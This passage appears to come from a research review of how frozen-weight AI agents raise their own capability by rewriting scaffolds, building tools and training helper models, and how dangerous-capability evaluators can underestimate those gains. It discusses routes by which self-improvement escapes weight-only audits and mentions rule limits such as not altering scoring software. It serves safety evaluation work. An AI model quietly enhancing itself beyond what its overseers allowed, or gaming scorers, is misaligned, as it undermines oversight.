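| AppWorld | 180 | 45.6% to 55.0% (82 to 99) | 20.0% to 44.4% (36 to 80) | 41.1% to 77.8% (74 to 140) |

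All nine combinations improved, but the acceptance rule made that likely because it rejects any edit that lowers the held-out score. GLM-5's gain on SWE-bench Verified was only one more successful attempt out of 66. On Terminal-Bench, MiniMax gained 21 points on held-out tasks but only 7 on the practice tasks whose failures it had analyzed. One would expect the opposite, which suggests that luck played a part. The AppWorld results are more reliable because they come from 90 held-out tasks instead of about 21, and the gains for Qwen and GLM-5 are too large for this kind of luck to explain.

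Most of the edits resemble advice an experienced colleague would give. MiniMax added an instruction to create the required output file early and improve it later, and a rule that interrupts a run after 50 tool calls with a request for a summary and a change of approach. Qwen added a check for missing software and a ban on repeating a failed command unchanged. On one task, Qwen with its original scaffold wrote the required script, ran into errors while editing it, and deleted it before stopping. With the new scaffold, a failed tool call triggered a reminder about the missing file, and Qwen wrote it again and tested it. GLM-5 had been losing its settings between shell commands, so it added an instruction to store them permanently.

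On AppWorld, Qwen more than doubled its held-out score with two additions to its written instructions. One distinguished tasks that need an action from those that need an answer, and the other told the model to read every page of a list before acting. So an agent that can edit only its prompt may still gain a great deal, at least when its failures come from repeated mistakes in how it approaches tasks.

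Self-Harness is close to self-elicitation, but the researchers' system helped the agent by sorting the failures into groups before the agent saw them, keeping records of earlier edits and running the tests. An agent working alone would have to build or find such a system. It could also get better results, since it wouldn't be limited to small changes in one file.

### Forty software repairs at Google

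Shah and Kathrotia, who work at Google, also ran their own experiment, the one IT之家 reported, to compare several ways of improving the same scaffold. They used 60 repair tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench. Forty came from SymPy, a mathematics library, and twenty from Django, a framework for building websites. They used twelve SymPy tasks for practice and eight to check edits, which left twenty held-out tasks from each project.

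The starting scaffold was 142 lines of Python in four files. It handled the conversation history, a 12-turn limit, a few tools and a final check that always passed. Gemini 3.8 Flash did the tasks. With this scaffold, it usually either spent all 12 turns rereading large files or declared itself finished without changing anything. A different model, Gemini 4 Carbon, proposed edits to the scaffold, with Gemini 4 Argon as a fallback. The result therefore applies to self-elicitation only if the deployed agent can call a comparable model.

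| Method | Search runs | Held-out tasks solved | 95% interval | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 0 | 2 of 40 (5.0%) | 1–17% | 114,800 |
| Best of three attempts | 0 | 2 of 40 (5.0%) | 1–17% | 237,600 |
| Written rules only | 24 | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 0–13% | 60,500 |
| Free rewriting of all four files | 24 | 17 of 40 (42.5%) | 29–58% | 451,600 |
| One file at a time, with checks | 100 | 16 of 40 (40.0%) | 26–55% | 46,700 |

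The intervals are not in the paper. They follow from the counts by a standard formula, the Wilson interval, which for a success rate $\hat p$ on $n$ tasks is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. Putting in $\hat p = 0.4$ and $n = 40$ gives 26% to 55%. The gain from 2 tasks to 16 is 35 points, and a matching calculation for the difference puts it somewhere between about 17 and 51 points. That is clearly more than zero. But an evaluator deciding how much room to leave below a danger threshold would act very differently on 17 points than on 51. To pin a 40% success rate down to within five points either way would take about 370 tasks.

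Shah and Kathrotia describe the improvement as eightfold. With only two successes at the start, the data are compatible with anything from a doubling to a thirtyfold rise, so the ratio is best ignored.

The other differences in the table are even smaller. The fall from 5% to 2.5% with written rules is one task, so the rules didn't help here, but this doesn't show that they did harm. Free rewriting also beat the checked method by only one task. Even these intervals are too narrow, because they account only for chance in which tasks were chosen. The results include one search for each method, and a second search with the same budget might have found a better or worse scaffold. An evaluator who wants to know the most an agent could gain should run the whole loop several times.

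Free rewriting used nearly ten times as many tokens per task as the checked method, a difference much too large to be explained by luck on one task. It used more mainly because the editor raised the turn limit from 12 to 28 and left long file and shell outputs in the conversation. Some of free rewriting's gain over the starting scaffold therefore comes from longer runs.

In the checked method, the editor worked through the files in turn. Its first edit shortened any tool output more than two turns old and added a status line, which raised scores on the practice and checking tasks fivefold. The second edit let the model view part of a file at a time and stopped it from finishing without changing anything. The third raised the turn limit to 18. Scores rose sharply on the practice tasks but fell on the checking tasks, and token use exceeded a cap of 110,000 per task, so the edit failed the check.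 The last accepted edit kept the model from finishing until its changed files compiled and a test had passed.

A token cap makes sense for a company that wants a cheap coding agent. In a test for dangerous capability, it could hide part of the gain, since an agent with plenty of compute can run scaffolds that waste tokens. It would be better to report both the strongest scaffold the search found, however many tokens it used, and the strongest one under a cap.

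The first written rule in the file was not to finish with an empty or untested change, yet the share of runs on the Django tasks that did so rose from 15% to 30%. When the editor put the same requirement into code, the share dropped to zero. Qwen's success with written rules on AppWorld suggests that the outcome depends on the model and the type of mistake. A written rule can correct a mistake caused by missing information, such as the need to read every page, but code is needed when the model doesn't follow its instructions.

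### Building tools during the task

All of these experiments improve the scaffold first and then test it, but a deployed agent may improve its scaffold while it is in use. In *TTHE* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agent rewrites its whole scaffold during use. Live-SWE-agent, an earlier system from Xia and colleagues at the University of Illinois, does the same with its tools.

Live-SWE-agent starts from mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines whose only tool is a shell. Xia and colleagues changed only the prompts. The opening instructions explain how to write a tool, meaning a script saved to a file, and say that a tool can serve any purpose and need not be general. After each step, they use a short message to prompt the agent to review its work and decide whether a new tool would help.

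Many of the tools are improved versions of ordinary commands. One editing tool prints a warning when the text to be replaced isn't there. The standard command doesn't, so an agent can believe it has made a change when it hasn't. One search tool skips irrelevant folders and shows only the first 20 matches, which keeps the conversation short. Other tools suit a single problem. For a library catalogue, the agent wrote a reader for MARC files, a format for bibliographic records, to see what the test data contained. It would have had little reason to write this before looking at the problem, and an evaluator preparing a toolkit in advance would probably not have included it.

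On all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, tool-building raised the success rate of four models by between 3.2 and 4.8 points. Claude 4.5 Sonnet went from 70.6% to 75.4%, and its average cost per problem rose from $0.56 to $0.68. A gain of this size in one model could be chance, but all four improved. On the 731 public problems of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, the same Claude model reached 45.8% with its own tools and 43.6% with SWE-agent, a scaffold of nearly 7,000 lines that engineers wrote for this kind of work. The difference of 2.2 points is a rough estimate of the net gain. Its standard error is about 2.6 points, so the safest reading is that the agent matched the engineers' tools within each task.

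The researchers also tested 50 problems with parts of the method removed, again using Claude 4.5 Sonnet:

| Instructions to the agent | Problems solved | Tools per problem |
|---|---|---|
| None about tools | 31 of 50 (62%) | 0 |
| Told at the start that it can build tools | 32 of 50 (64%) | 2.92 |
| Also reminded after every step | 38 of 50 (76%) | 3.28 |

If these figures are right, most of the gain depends on repeated reminders. The agent in the first row could have used its shell access to write tools, but the table lists none, though the researchers may not have looked for any. This is one of the few results on the difference between what an agent can do when asked and what it does unasked. However, the sample is small, and the 14-point gain between the first and last rows was only 4.8 points when the same two setups were compared on the full benchmark.

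Weaker models did worse with the method. On the same 50 problems, GPT-5-Nano dropped from 44% to 14%, because it didn't understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. GPT-5 rose from 60% to 68%. The gain seems to increase with the model's ability, so evaluators can't assume a small gain on one model will stay small on its successor. All of these models date from 2025.

Live-SWE-agent also discards its tools after each problem, so the results leave out any gain that builds up from one task to the next. Xia and colleagues propose saving the useful tools for later tasks, which an agent with persistent files could do.

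### Building a scaffold from scratch

*HarnessDev* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether a model could build a complete scaffold. The researchers gave six models a starting point that could parse text, register tools and keep a log, but had no working loop and scored zero on every benchmark. Each model built its scaffold inside an existing coding environment, Claude Code or Codex, and then ran it on unseen tasks. The researchers compared the scores with those of human-engineered scaffolds.

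The strongest builder was Claude Opus 4.8, with an overall score of 67.8 against 86.2 for the human references. The weakest, Seed 2.0 Pro, scored 22.8. Opus did much better in some fields than in others, as Wu and colleagues report:

| Work | Benchmark | Opus 4.8's own scaffold | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | SWE-Pro | 69.3% | 80.0% |
| Web research | BrowseComp | 52.4% | 92.2% |
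| Writing | EQ-Bench3 | 84.6 | 83.7 |
| Machine-learning experiments | MLE-bench | 32.9% | 24.0% |

Engineers have spent years on scaffolds for coding and web research, and the model's own scaffolds fell well short of theirs. If an evaluation used one of the engineers' scaffolds, this kind of rewriting would add little to the capability it measured. But in machine-learning experiments, the field closest to AI research, Opus beat the human reference by 8.9 points on MLE-bench. The benchmark consists of past data-science competitions, and the score is the share in which the agent's entry would have earned a medal. The researchers selected the references, though, and a better scaffold for MLE-bench may exist, in which case the net gain would be smaller or even negative.

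In a second stage, four of the models revised their scaffolds over ten rounds, using results from tasks they could see.

| Model | Gain on visible tasks | Gain on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 13.9 points | 1.4 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13.4 points | 3.2 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.9 points | 3.8 points |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.0 points | 4.4 points |

Opus had the smallest visible gain but the largest held-out gain. An evaluator who had only the visible scores would have ranked the four models in the reverse of their held-out order. Of the nine versions that the models chose as final, only two matched the best held-out score that the same model had reached. The gains also depended heavily on which model ran the scaffold, so a version that helps the model that wrote it may do nothing for another agent that copies it.

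## Checking whether a measured gain is real and carries over

Before using a measured gain, an evaluator has to find out where it came from. Part of it may come from a poor starting scaffold, a faulty scoring script, or changes that help only on the practice tasks. A measured gain can also be too small if the search tries only a few kinds of change. This matters at least as much for safety, because it makes the agent look worse at improving itself than it is.

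### Weak starting scaffolds

Most of the largest published gains start from a minimal scaffold, like the 142 lines of code in Google's experiment. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also starts from minimal scaffolds, but it compares its results with those of human-designed agents and reports doing better in thirteen settings across four fields. This comparison is more informative than the gain over the starting scaffold, though it depends on how good the human-designed agents were. In one example, coding agents often committed their changes before submitting them, which left the grader with an empty patch. Adding a check just before submission raised the pass rate by over 2%. If the evaluators' own scaffold lacks such a check, the agent will get credit for a repair that any engineer could have made.

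METR has compared its own fairly plain scaffolds with specialised ones. It usually measures an agent's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. Most of its measurements use either ReAct, which takes an action, looks at the result and repeats, or Triframe, which has one helper suggest a strategy before each action, several propose actions and several more rate them. Sceptics suspected that these scaffolds made models look weaker than they were, since Anthropic and OpenAI had worked hard on Claude Code and Codex and optimised them for their own models. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with Opus 4.5 in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe.

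Claude Code did not do detectably better than ReAct, nor Codex than Triframe. The comparison used the bootstrap, which resamples the results at random many times and counts how often each scaffold comes out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which is weak evidence that Triframe is better. To check whether Claude Code needed more tokens, the researcher raised its limit from 8 million to 32 million, and the time horizon barely changed.

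This is fairly good evidence that a better scaffold would add little to a competent general-purpose one, at least on METR's tasks. But both models date from 2025, and people usually supervise Claude Code and Codex while they work. In Codex, GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering further help, even though there was no user to respond. METR also has few long tasks, as one of its researchers conceded in a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong. A scaffold that helped only on very long tasks, where saved tools and notes should matter most, could therefore go unnoticed. The ARC-AGI-3 results also show that a general scaffold can be far from the best one for a particular kind of work.

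*JIT-Agent* describes a model trained to write scaffolds for other models. Its scaffolds are competitive with the coding environments Claude Code and OpenCode. Matching Claude Code is a modest achievement if Claude Code is no better than a plain loop, as METR's comparison suggests, but that comparison used different tasks and models.

Evaluators can get a rough idea of the room above their own scaffold by running several good scaffolds with the same model on the same tasks. They count the tasks that at least one scaffold solves and subtract the number that the best single scaffold solves. Part of the difference is luck, because five scaffolds also means five attempts. Suppose that all five are equally good and each solves any given task with probability 0.3. Each then solves about 30% of the tasks, but at least one of them solves

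$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^5 = 83\%.$$

The evaluator should also run the best scaffold five times and count the tasks it solves at least once. Only a higher count than this is evidence that a different design would solve more tasks.

### Faulty scoring and answer formats

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues wrote their own scorer for SWE-bench Lite because they wanted a score after every revision, and the official one scores only the final version. They first tested it on 50 repairs already known to be correct, and it rejected 23. They fixed the main causes and rebuilt the task set. METR found a milder fault in its own scoring code, which rejected some correct answers for extra spaces or line breaks. With scorers like these, a scaffold edit can raise the score by changing which correct answers the scorer accepts.

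Even when a scorer works as intended, a model's score can rise without the model becoming more capable. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) covers GEPA, a method in which a model repeatedly rewrites a prompt after reviewing what went wrong. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's share of exact matches from 85.2% to 90.8%, more than chance in the choice of problems would explain. The new prompt told the model to print only the final answer and to follow the answer key's conventions, such as giving exact values instead of decimals. This turned some near-misses into exact matches, so part of the gain did not require better mathematics, even though the gain held on problems the search had not used.

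A new prompt can raise a score by getting the model to write its answers in the format the scorer expects. Evaluators can detect this by regrading the old and new answers with a more lenient scorer, one that treats 0.5 and 1/2 as equal. If most of the gain disappears, the new prompt mainly corrected the measurement. That is still somewhat concerning, because it means the original test understated what the model could do.

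### Overfitting to the practice tasks

An agent that revises its scaffold many times against the same tasks will pick up some changes that help only on those tasks, even without trying to cheat. Each round keeps the version with the best score, and a version can score well because it is better, because it was lucky or because it happens to suit those tasks.

Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, measured how much of a gain carries over to other benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 revised a scaffold using 120 legal tasks from the Harvey LAB benchmark. The researchers then ran the finished scaffold, unchanged, on 40 unseen Harvey LAB tasks and on three other benchmarks of professional work (JobBench, GDPval and APEX-Agents). They did the same with four earlier methods, all starting from the same scaffold and testing the same number of candidates. The table shows how many points each method gained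 or lost relative to the starting scaffold, calculated from the published scores.

| Method | Practice tasks | Unseen tasks, same benchmark | Average of three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | +3.6 | +2.3 | +1.0 |
| HarnessX | +2.4 | +2.2 | 0.0 |
| TTHE | +1.7 | +1.6 | −1.7 |
| Agentic Harness Engineering | +1.3 | +1.8 | −0.5 |
| RRSI | +1.1 | +2.3 | +4.0 |

All five methods gained about two points on unseen tasks from the same benchmark, and only the results on other benchmarks showed that not all the improvements were general. Held-out tasks should therefore include some with different tools and a different scorer. When the concern is a dangerous capability, they should also include the tasks the developer uses to judge whether its capability threshold has been crossed. The ranking of the methods is less certain than this lesson, because differences of a point or so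 could be chance and the people who ran the comparison also designed the winning method.

RRSI, short for "regularized recursive self-improvement", works by limiting the usual search. A critic, which is also Opus 4.8, rejects any edit that refers to particular tasks or answers before it gets a score. The number of edits allowed in one proposal falls as the search goes on, so it becomes easier to tell which edit caused a change. Before the search begins, the researchers also score the unchanged scaffold several times to estimate $\delta$, the amount by which its score varies by chance. A new version $H'$ has to satisfy

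$$\hat S(H') \ge S^* - \delta,$$

where $\hat S$ is the measured score on the practice tasks and $S^*$ is the best such score so far. Without this rule, a search could drift downhill through a series of drops that each look like noise. A version that clearly improves the score may also use more tokens, but the increase allowed depends on the size of the improvement.

When the researchers removed all of these limits, the gain on the practice tasks rose from 1.1 points to 3.4, but the gain on the three other benchmarks fell from 4.0 to 0.6. An evaluator looking for the largest gain an agent could carry over to a dangerous task should use limits like these, because an unrestricted search can produce a higher practice score but a weaker agent. Removing the limits also raised token use from 2.42 million per attempt to 3.80 million. The starting scaffold used only 1.56 million, so part of RRSI's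 own gain probably comes from longer runs.

RRSI's largest gains were 14.1 points on practice tasks and 4.7 on another benchmark, but the two numbers don't belong together. Gemini 3.5 Flash gained the 14.1 points on command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, and Opus 4.8 gained the 4.7 points on JobBench. The Gemini scaffold gained only 2.2 points when the researchers moved it to SWE-bench Verified. Since a model that already scores highly has less room to rise, it is fairer to compare the share of failures that each scaffold removed,

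$$\frac{S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}}}{100 - S_{\text{before}}}.$$

For Gemini this was 40% on Terminal-Bench and 9% on SWE-bench Verified. For Opus, which developed its own scaffold on the same tasks, it was 23% and 10%.

Two benchmarks with different names can also share tasks. Opus developed a scaffold on the EngDesign benchmark, and the unseen test for that scaffold, Frontier-Eng, contains seven problems derived from EngDesign. Following RRSI, *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives no credit for these problems but still counts them in the total, so the overlap can't raise the score.

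According to *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), gains in other work on scaffolds also carry over only partly to unseen tasks. How much carries over seems to depend on how varied the practice tasks are. In *The Trinity* (2026), a system improved the parts around a fixed model using 28 benchmarks at once. Over four rounds, its average score rose from 39.1 to 73.2 on those benchmarks and from 42.1 to 64.1 on 16 unseen ones. A change that helps across 28 benchmarks is less likely to exploit the quirks of one. An agent deployed on varied work would have a similar advantage over one that an evaluator trained on a single benchmark.

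*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) reports weaker results. Models working on ARC-AGI-3 could build substantial scaffolds by themselves, but some revisions raised the score on development tasks and lowered it on held-out ones. Lower running cost was not a reliable sign of improvement either. Of the 18 final scaffolds that were cheaper to run, only five gained more than five points on held-out tasks. Choosing among the saved versions by development score recovered part of the loss, though the researchers specified that rule only afterwards. Negative results like these may be underreported. In *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026) observe that researchers typically report self-improvement methods as wins on the one benchmark where they help.

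### Moving a scaffold to another model

A deployed agent may copy a scaffold that another model wrote, or its operators may put a new model into an old scaffold. In Google's experiment, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 16 of 40 held-out tasks with a scaffold built one file at a time and 17 with a freely rewritten one. The researchers then put a stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon, into both scaffolds without adapting them. According to ITHome (IT之家), Argon solved 15 tasks (37.5%) with the file-by-file scaffold and 12 (30.0%) with the freely rewritten one.

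Shah and Kathrotia attribute the larger drop to the length of Argon's reasoning, which built up over 28 turns because the freely rewritten scaffold never shortened the conversation. This is plausible, but a gap of three tasks out of 40 could easily be chance. The two scores also don't show how much either scaffold helped Argon. An evaluator would need Argon's score with the starting scaffold to measure that, and its score with the best scaffold anyone had tested it in to measure the net gain.

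Xia, Han and colleagues tested the scaffold developed with Gemini 3.5 Flash against the starting scaffold on a much weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The weaker model's Terminal-Bench score rose from 11.2% with the starting scaffold to 14.6% with the developed one, or about three more successes on 89 tasks.

A scaffold that helps one model can also harm another. Huxiu's *谷歌论文发布CRSI框架与SIM自我改进记忆，Gemini可继承Claude Opus经验持续递归自我改进* (2026) describes a scaffold that had worked well for Claude Opus but gave Gemini a lower score than Gemini's own starting scaffold. The researchers, from Google and Pennsylvania State University, said this happened because the code showed what Opus had changed but not why. When Gemini revised the scaffold further, it could therefore delete an important repair or retry something that had already failed. The researchers then also gave Gemini a log of the problem behind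 each change and the change's expected and actual effects. After further revision, Gemini scored 84.75 on office tasks, 11.33 points higher than when it had inherited only the code. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a new model will gain nothing from a scaffold that fails on it at first, especially if the agent can read its predecessor's notes.

### Searches that try too little

Ursekar and colleagues ran 105 experiments in which coding agents tried to improve other agents. The coding agents almost always changed the prompt first and preferred prompt edits to changes in the target agent's structure. The best configurations gained about 8–9% on average over the starting agent on three benchmarks that depend on using tools, but almost nothing on GPQA and MATH, which depend mainly on reasoning.

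In the tool-use experiments, the best version usually appeared before the halfway point. This could mean little remained to find, but with so few kinds of edit, it could equally mean the agents had stopped looking in new places. Each run also allowed only eight full evaluations. An evaluator can check for a narrow search by sorting the edits by the part of the scaffold they changed. If nearly all of them are prompt edits, the experiment has measured little more than how well the agent writes prompts. RRSI partly addresses this by reserving some of the next edits for parts of the scaffold the search hasn't touched when the score stops moving by more than chance.

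The coding agent's tools and instructions also affected the gains. Claude Code gained 3% on average with its ordinary tools, but 8% when Ursekar's team added structured run records and saved versions. Instructions that included a library of known design patterns produced the highest scores but occasional severe losses, while instructions to test one change at a time produced smaller, steadier gains. A company building a product might prefer steady gains. An evaluator who needs to know how far an agent could get should use the riskier instructions, run the agent many times and confirm the best version on fresh tasks, because a deployed agent with enough time can also discard its failed attempts.

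These experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, and newer models may search more widely. In at least some cases, there are better scaffolds than the ones a model finds alone. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* points to systems in which people steered the process and got stronger scaffolds for some of the same models.

### Writing a good update and benefiting from it

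When one model both writes a scaffold update and works with it, a small gain could mean that the update was poor or that the model made poor use of it. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, separated the two by pairing different models. One model does the tasks, and another, the "evolver", reads the records and updates the scaffold. Let $\Delta(f, e)$ be the gain of task model $f$ when evolver $e$ writes the updates. Then

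$$\Delta_{\text{update}}(e) = \operatorname*{mean}_{f} \Delta(f, e), \qquad \Delta_{\text{benefit}}(f) = \max_{e} \Delta(f, e).$$

An evolver's rating is its average effect on three task models, while a task model's rating is its largest gain with any of three evolvers.

The seven evolvers differed surprisingly little. On each of three benchmarks, the best and worst were at most 3.1 points apart, and no model was best on all three. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest, produced the largest average gain on one benchmark, 3.8 points compared with 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. In one data-stream processing task, Opus kept leaving out a filter. Qwen and Opus each wrote instructions with essentially the same steps, and Opus could solve the task with either set.

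The gains differed much more across task models. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-235B gained 19.3 points, while the weaker Qwen3-32B gained 4.4 and the stronger Opus 4.6 gained 2.6. Opus probably gained little because it already solved most of the problems. Qwen3-32B had plenty of room to improve, but it opened the saved instructions only 25% of the time, compared with about 96% for strong models. When it did open them, it strayed from them much faster than strong models did as a task went on.

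The evolvers may not be as similar when they make larger changes. The models could edit only saved skills on two of the benchmarks, and skills, prompts and memories on the third. The tool interfaces and the rules for running tasks stayed fixed. A small model may be able to write a useful page of advice but not a good scaffold in code. In HarnessDev, where models had to build the whole scaffold, their results differed widely.

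An experiment by Xue and Yang (2026), summarised by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, also suggests that strong models have an advantage when the task is less restricted. Xue and Yang let a model design its own improvement process as it ran. With a strong model, this beat procedures people had designed in advance, including a reflective method of the same type as GEPA, but it did worse than those procedures with a medium model. The experiment compared improvement methods with each other, so it doesn't show that the medium model ended up worse than it started.

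These results suggest two ways a test could underestimate a strong model. If the benchmark is easy, the model has little left to gain, and if people have set the improvement procedure in advance, the model can't use its skill at designing one. An evaluator should choose tasks that the model mostly fails and let it design its own improvement procedure in at least some runs.

### Whether frozen weights set a ceiling

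Evaluators would not have to try every scaffold if some limit on self-improvement applied to all of them. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues derive such a limit from the fact that total gains can't exceed $1 - V_0$, the room left above the first draft. If every round gained at least a fixed amount $c$, improvement could last at most $(1 - V_0)/c$ rounds, which is 12 rounds when $V_0 = 0.4$ and $c = 0.05$. But gains of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and then 0.3 also fit within the limit, so three small gains don't rule out a large one in the fourth round.

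The argument also depends on the quality scale having a maximum, which a success rate has (100%) but a time horizon does not. Gains on a benchmark may shrink only because the agent is already close to the maximum score.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give an example of how a rewritten scaffold could let a frozen model achieve more while staying below its ceiling. An agent writes a script that runs tests in isolation and keeps it for later rounds. The script lets it check repairs it couldn't check before, and so complete some that were out of reach. By contrast, running more copies and picking the best answer only reaches the highest of the copies' ceilings sooner.

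Gains did shrink in practice. When a coding agent revised its work on 55 problems, the average gain per round with Claude Sonnet fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029. But the average included problems already solved, which couldn't improve, and the unsolved ones were harder. Either effect could explain the fall without any ceiling on improvement. In 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company, the amount of changed code also fell from one saved change to the next, but it fell in 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools too. The scaffold stayed fixed in these tests, whereas the system in *The Trinity* kept revising its agent's modules. Even so, 15.6 points of its 22-point gain on unseen benchmarks came in the first of four rounds, so rewriting a scaffold doesn't by itself prevent gains from shrinking.

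The experiment that would decide the matter, which Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose but did not run, uses one fixed model and a ladder of four scaffolds:

| Rung | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| S0 | Work without tools |
| S1 | Run tests |
| S2 | Also search or retrieve code |
| S3 | Also write tools during a run and keep them for later rounds |

The agent would work through every round on every task, even after a success, so that all rounds could be compared on the same tasks. Besides the gain per round, researchers would record coverage, the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Coverage helps to distinguish solving new tasks from solving the same tasks more reliably. If an agent solves a task with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of solving the task at least once in $k$ attempts is $1 - (1-p)^k$. A scaffold that raises $p$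 from 2% to 20% makes a single attempt ten times as likely to succeed, but with the old scaffold the agent already had an 87% chance of solving the task within 100 attempts. If $p$ rises from zero to 20%, the new scaffold lets the agent solve a task that it could not solve before.

If rewriting a scaffold extends what a frozen model can reach, coverage should level off higher on the rungs that add reach, and only on S3 could that level rise during a run. If coverage is the same on all four rungs, these scaffolds don't extend the model's reach, and an auditor who checks only the weights won't miss any gain in reach on those tasks. The evaluator would still have to account for reliability, because an agent that needs five attempts instead of fifty is much more useful to an attacker who risks discovery with every failure.

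## Testing whether an agent can train useful helper models

An agent whose own weights are frozen can still become more capable by training a helper model. The helper can learn from far more examples than fit in a prompt, and a small one needs so little compute that the agent can call it thousands of times.

A small model with the right training can beat a much larger one that has only received instructions. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) describes a small Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts at a task and makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well. The Qwen model had the best final result on 8 of 12 machine-learning engineering tasks, compared with larger models that included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, its result was the best of 128 attempts, and people designed the training.

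To train a useful helper model by itself, an agent needs data, a base model, GPU time and a score that measures how well the finished model does its intended job. In Ding and Zhan (2026), four agents, including one running on Claude Opus 5, fine-tuned open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. The paper, *Trains but Doesn't Learn*, describes a failure in which the training loss (the model's error on its training examples) falls and every monitoring signal looks healthy, yet the finished model is no better than the base model. An agent that checked only the loss would keep the new model without knowing that training had not improved it.

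### Ten hours on one GPU

The main test of this skill covers post-training, the work that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant that follows instructions. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a base model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. The agent had to train the model to score as high as possible on the benchmark. It received no starter code, data or suggested method, and could choose its own. It was not allowed to train on the test questions, alter the scoring software or submit a different model. The four base models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B) and seven benchmarks make 28 combinations, and the GPU time for each costs at most about $30.

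In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained Gemma-3-4B to write Python functions. The untrained model solved none of the 20 problems the agent tried it on. The agent found a dataset of coding exercises online, wrote a training script with a filter to remove exercises that matched the test, and started training on about 203,000 examples. The job timed out 38% of the way through. With under four hours left, the agent cut the set to 20,000 examples. It then found a missing configuration file, and the model scored 28.7%. The agent trained again on 30,000 examples, and the final score was 37.3%. The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model calls.

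Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Only agents running on Claude tried reinforcement learning, always as a second stage. Agents rewrote their training scripts up to ten times, but mostly to adjust the data and settings. *RSI-Prime* (2026) cites a similar finding by Lim and colleagues, whose agents could repair their code and repeat the training but rarely revised their first strategy. Many agents stopped after two or three hours, although longer runs tended to score higher.

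In the ICML conference version of *PostTrainBench*, the best agent averages 27.9%, while the official instruction-tuned versions of the same four base models average 51.1%. Newer agents may well score higher, and Epoch AI charts results from the benchmark's public leaderboard. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several methods that have raised scores by adding structure to the agent's work. One of them, AutoTrainess, gives the agent explicit procedures for planning, preparing data, training, evaluating and keeping logs.

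An earlier version of the paper, in which Claude Opus 4.6 led with 23.2%, gives results for each benchmark, averaged over the four base models:

| Benchmark | Untrained | Untrained, with examples in the prompt | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
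| HumanEval (Python functions) | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 70.2% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 9.5% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

The average weights each benchmark $i$ by

$$\hat w_i \propto \frac{1}{s_i^{\text{official}} - s_i^{\text{untrained}}},$$

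where $s_i$ is the score on it. Closing the whole gap between the untrained and official scores is therefore worth the same 6.2 points on any benchmark.

The untrained scores are low partly because the test puts questions in a chat format that base models handle badly. On GPQA, these models score well below the 25% expected from guessing. Putting examples in the prompt and dropping the chat format raises the average to 18.1% without any training, so the trained models' 5.1-point lead over that average is a fairer measure of what Opus achieved. Function calling alone contributes about 5.5 points to that lead, and on the other six benchmarks combined, the trained models did slightly worse than the untrained ones with examples.

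Agents beat the official models in three cases. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's version, and an agent trained SmolLM3-3B to 91% on the same benchmark, compared with 84%. The third result was 33% compared with 31% on GPQA, a difference that could easily be chance on a test of 448 questions. The agents could focus on one benchmark, while Google and Hugging Face were building general assistants. A helper model needs only narrow skill, so for self-elicitation the best results on single tasks matter more than the 27.9% average.

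The agent's scaffold also affects its score. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 19.7% in Codex but 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold. The lower score is barely above that of the untrained models, so an evaluator who had used only OpenCode might have concluded that the agent couldn't train models.

### Runs that broke the rules

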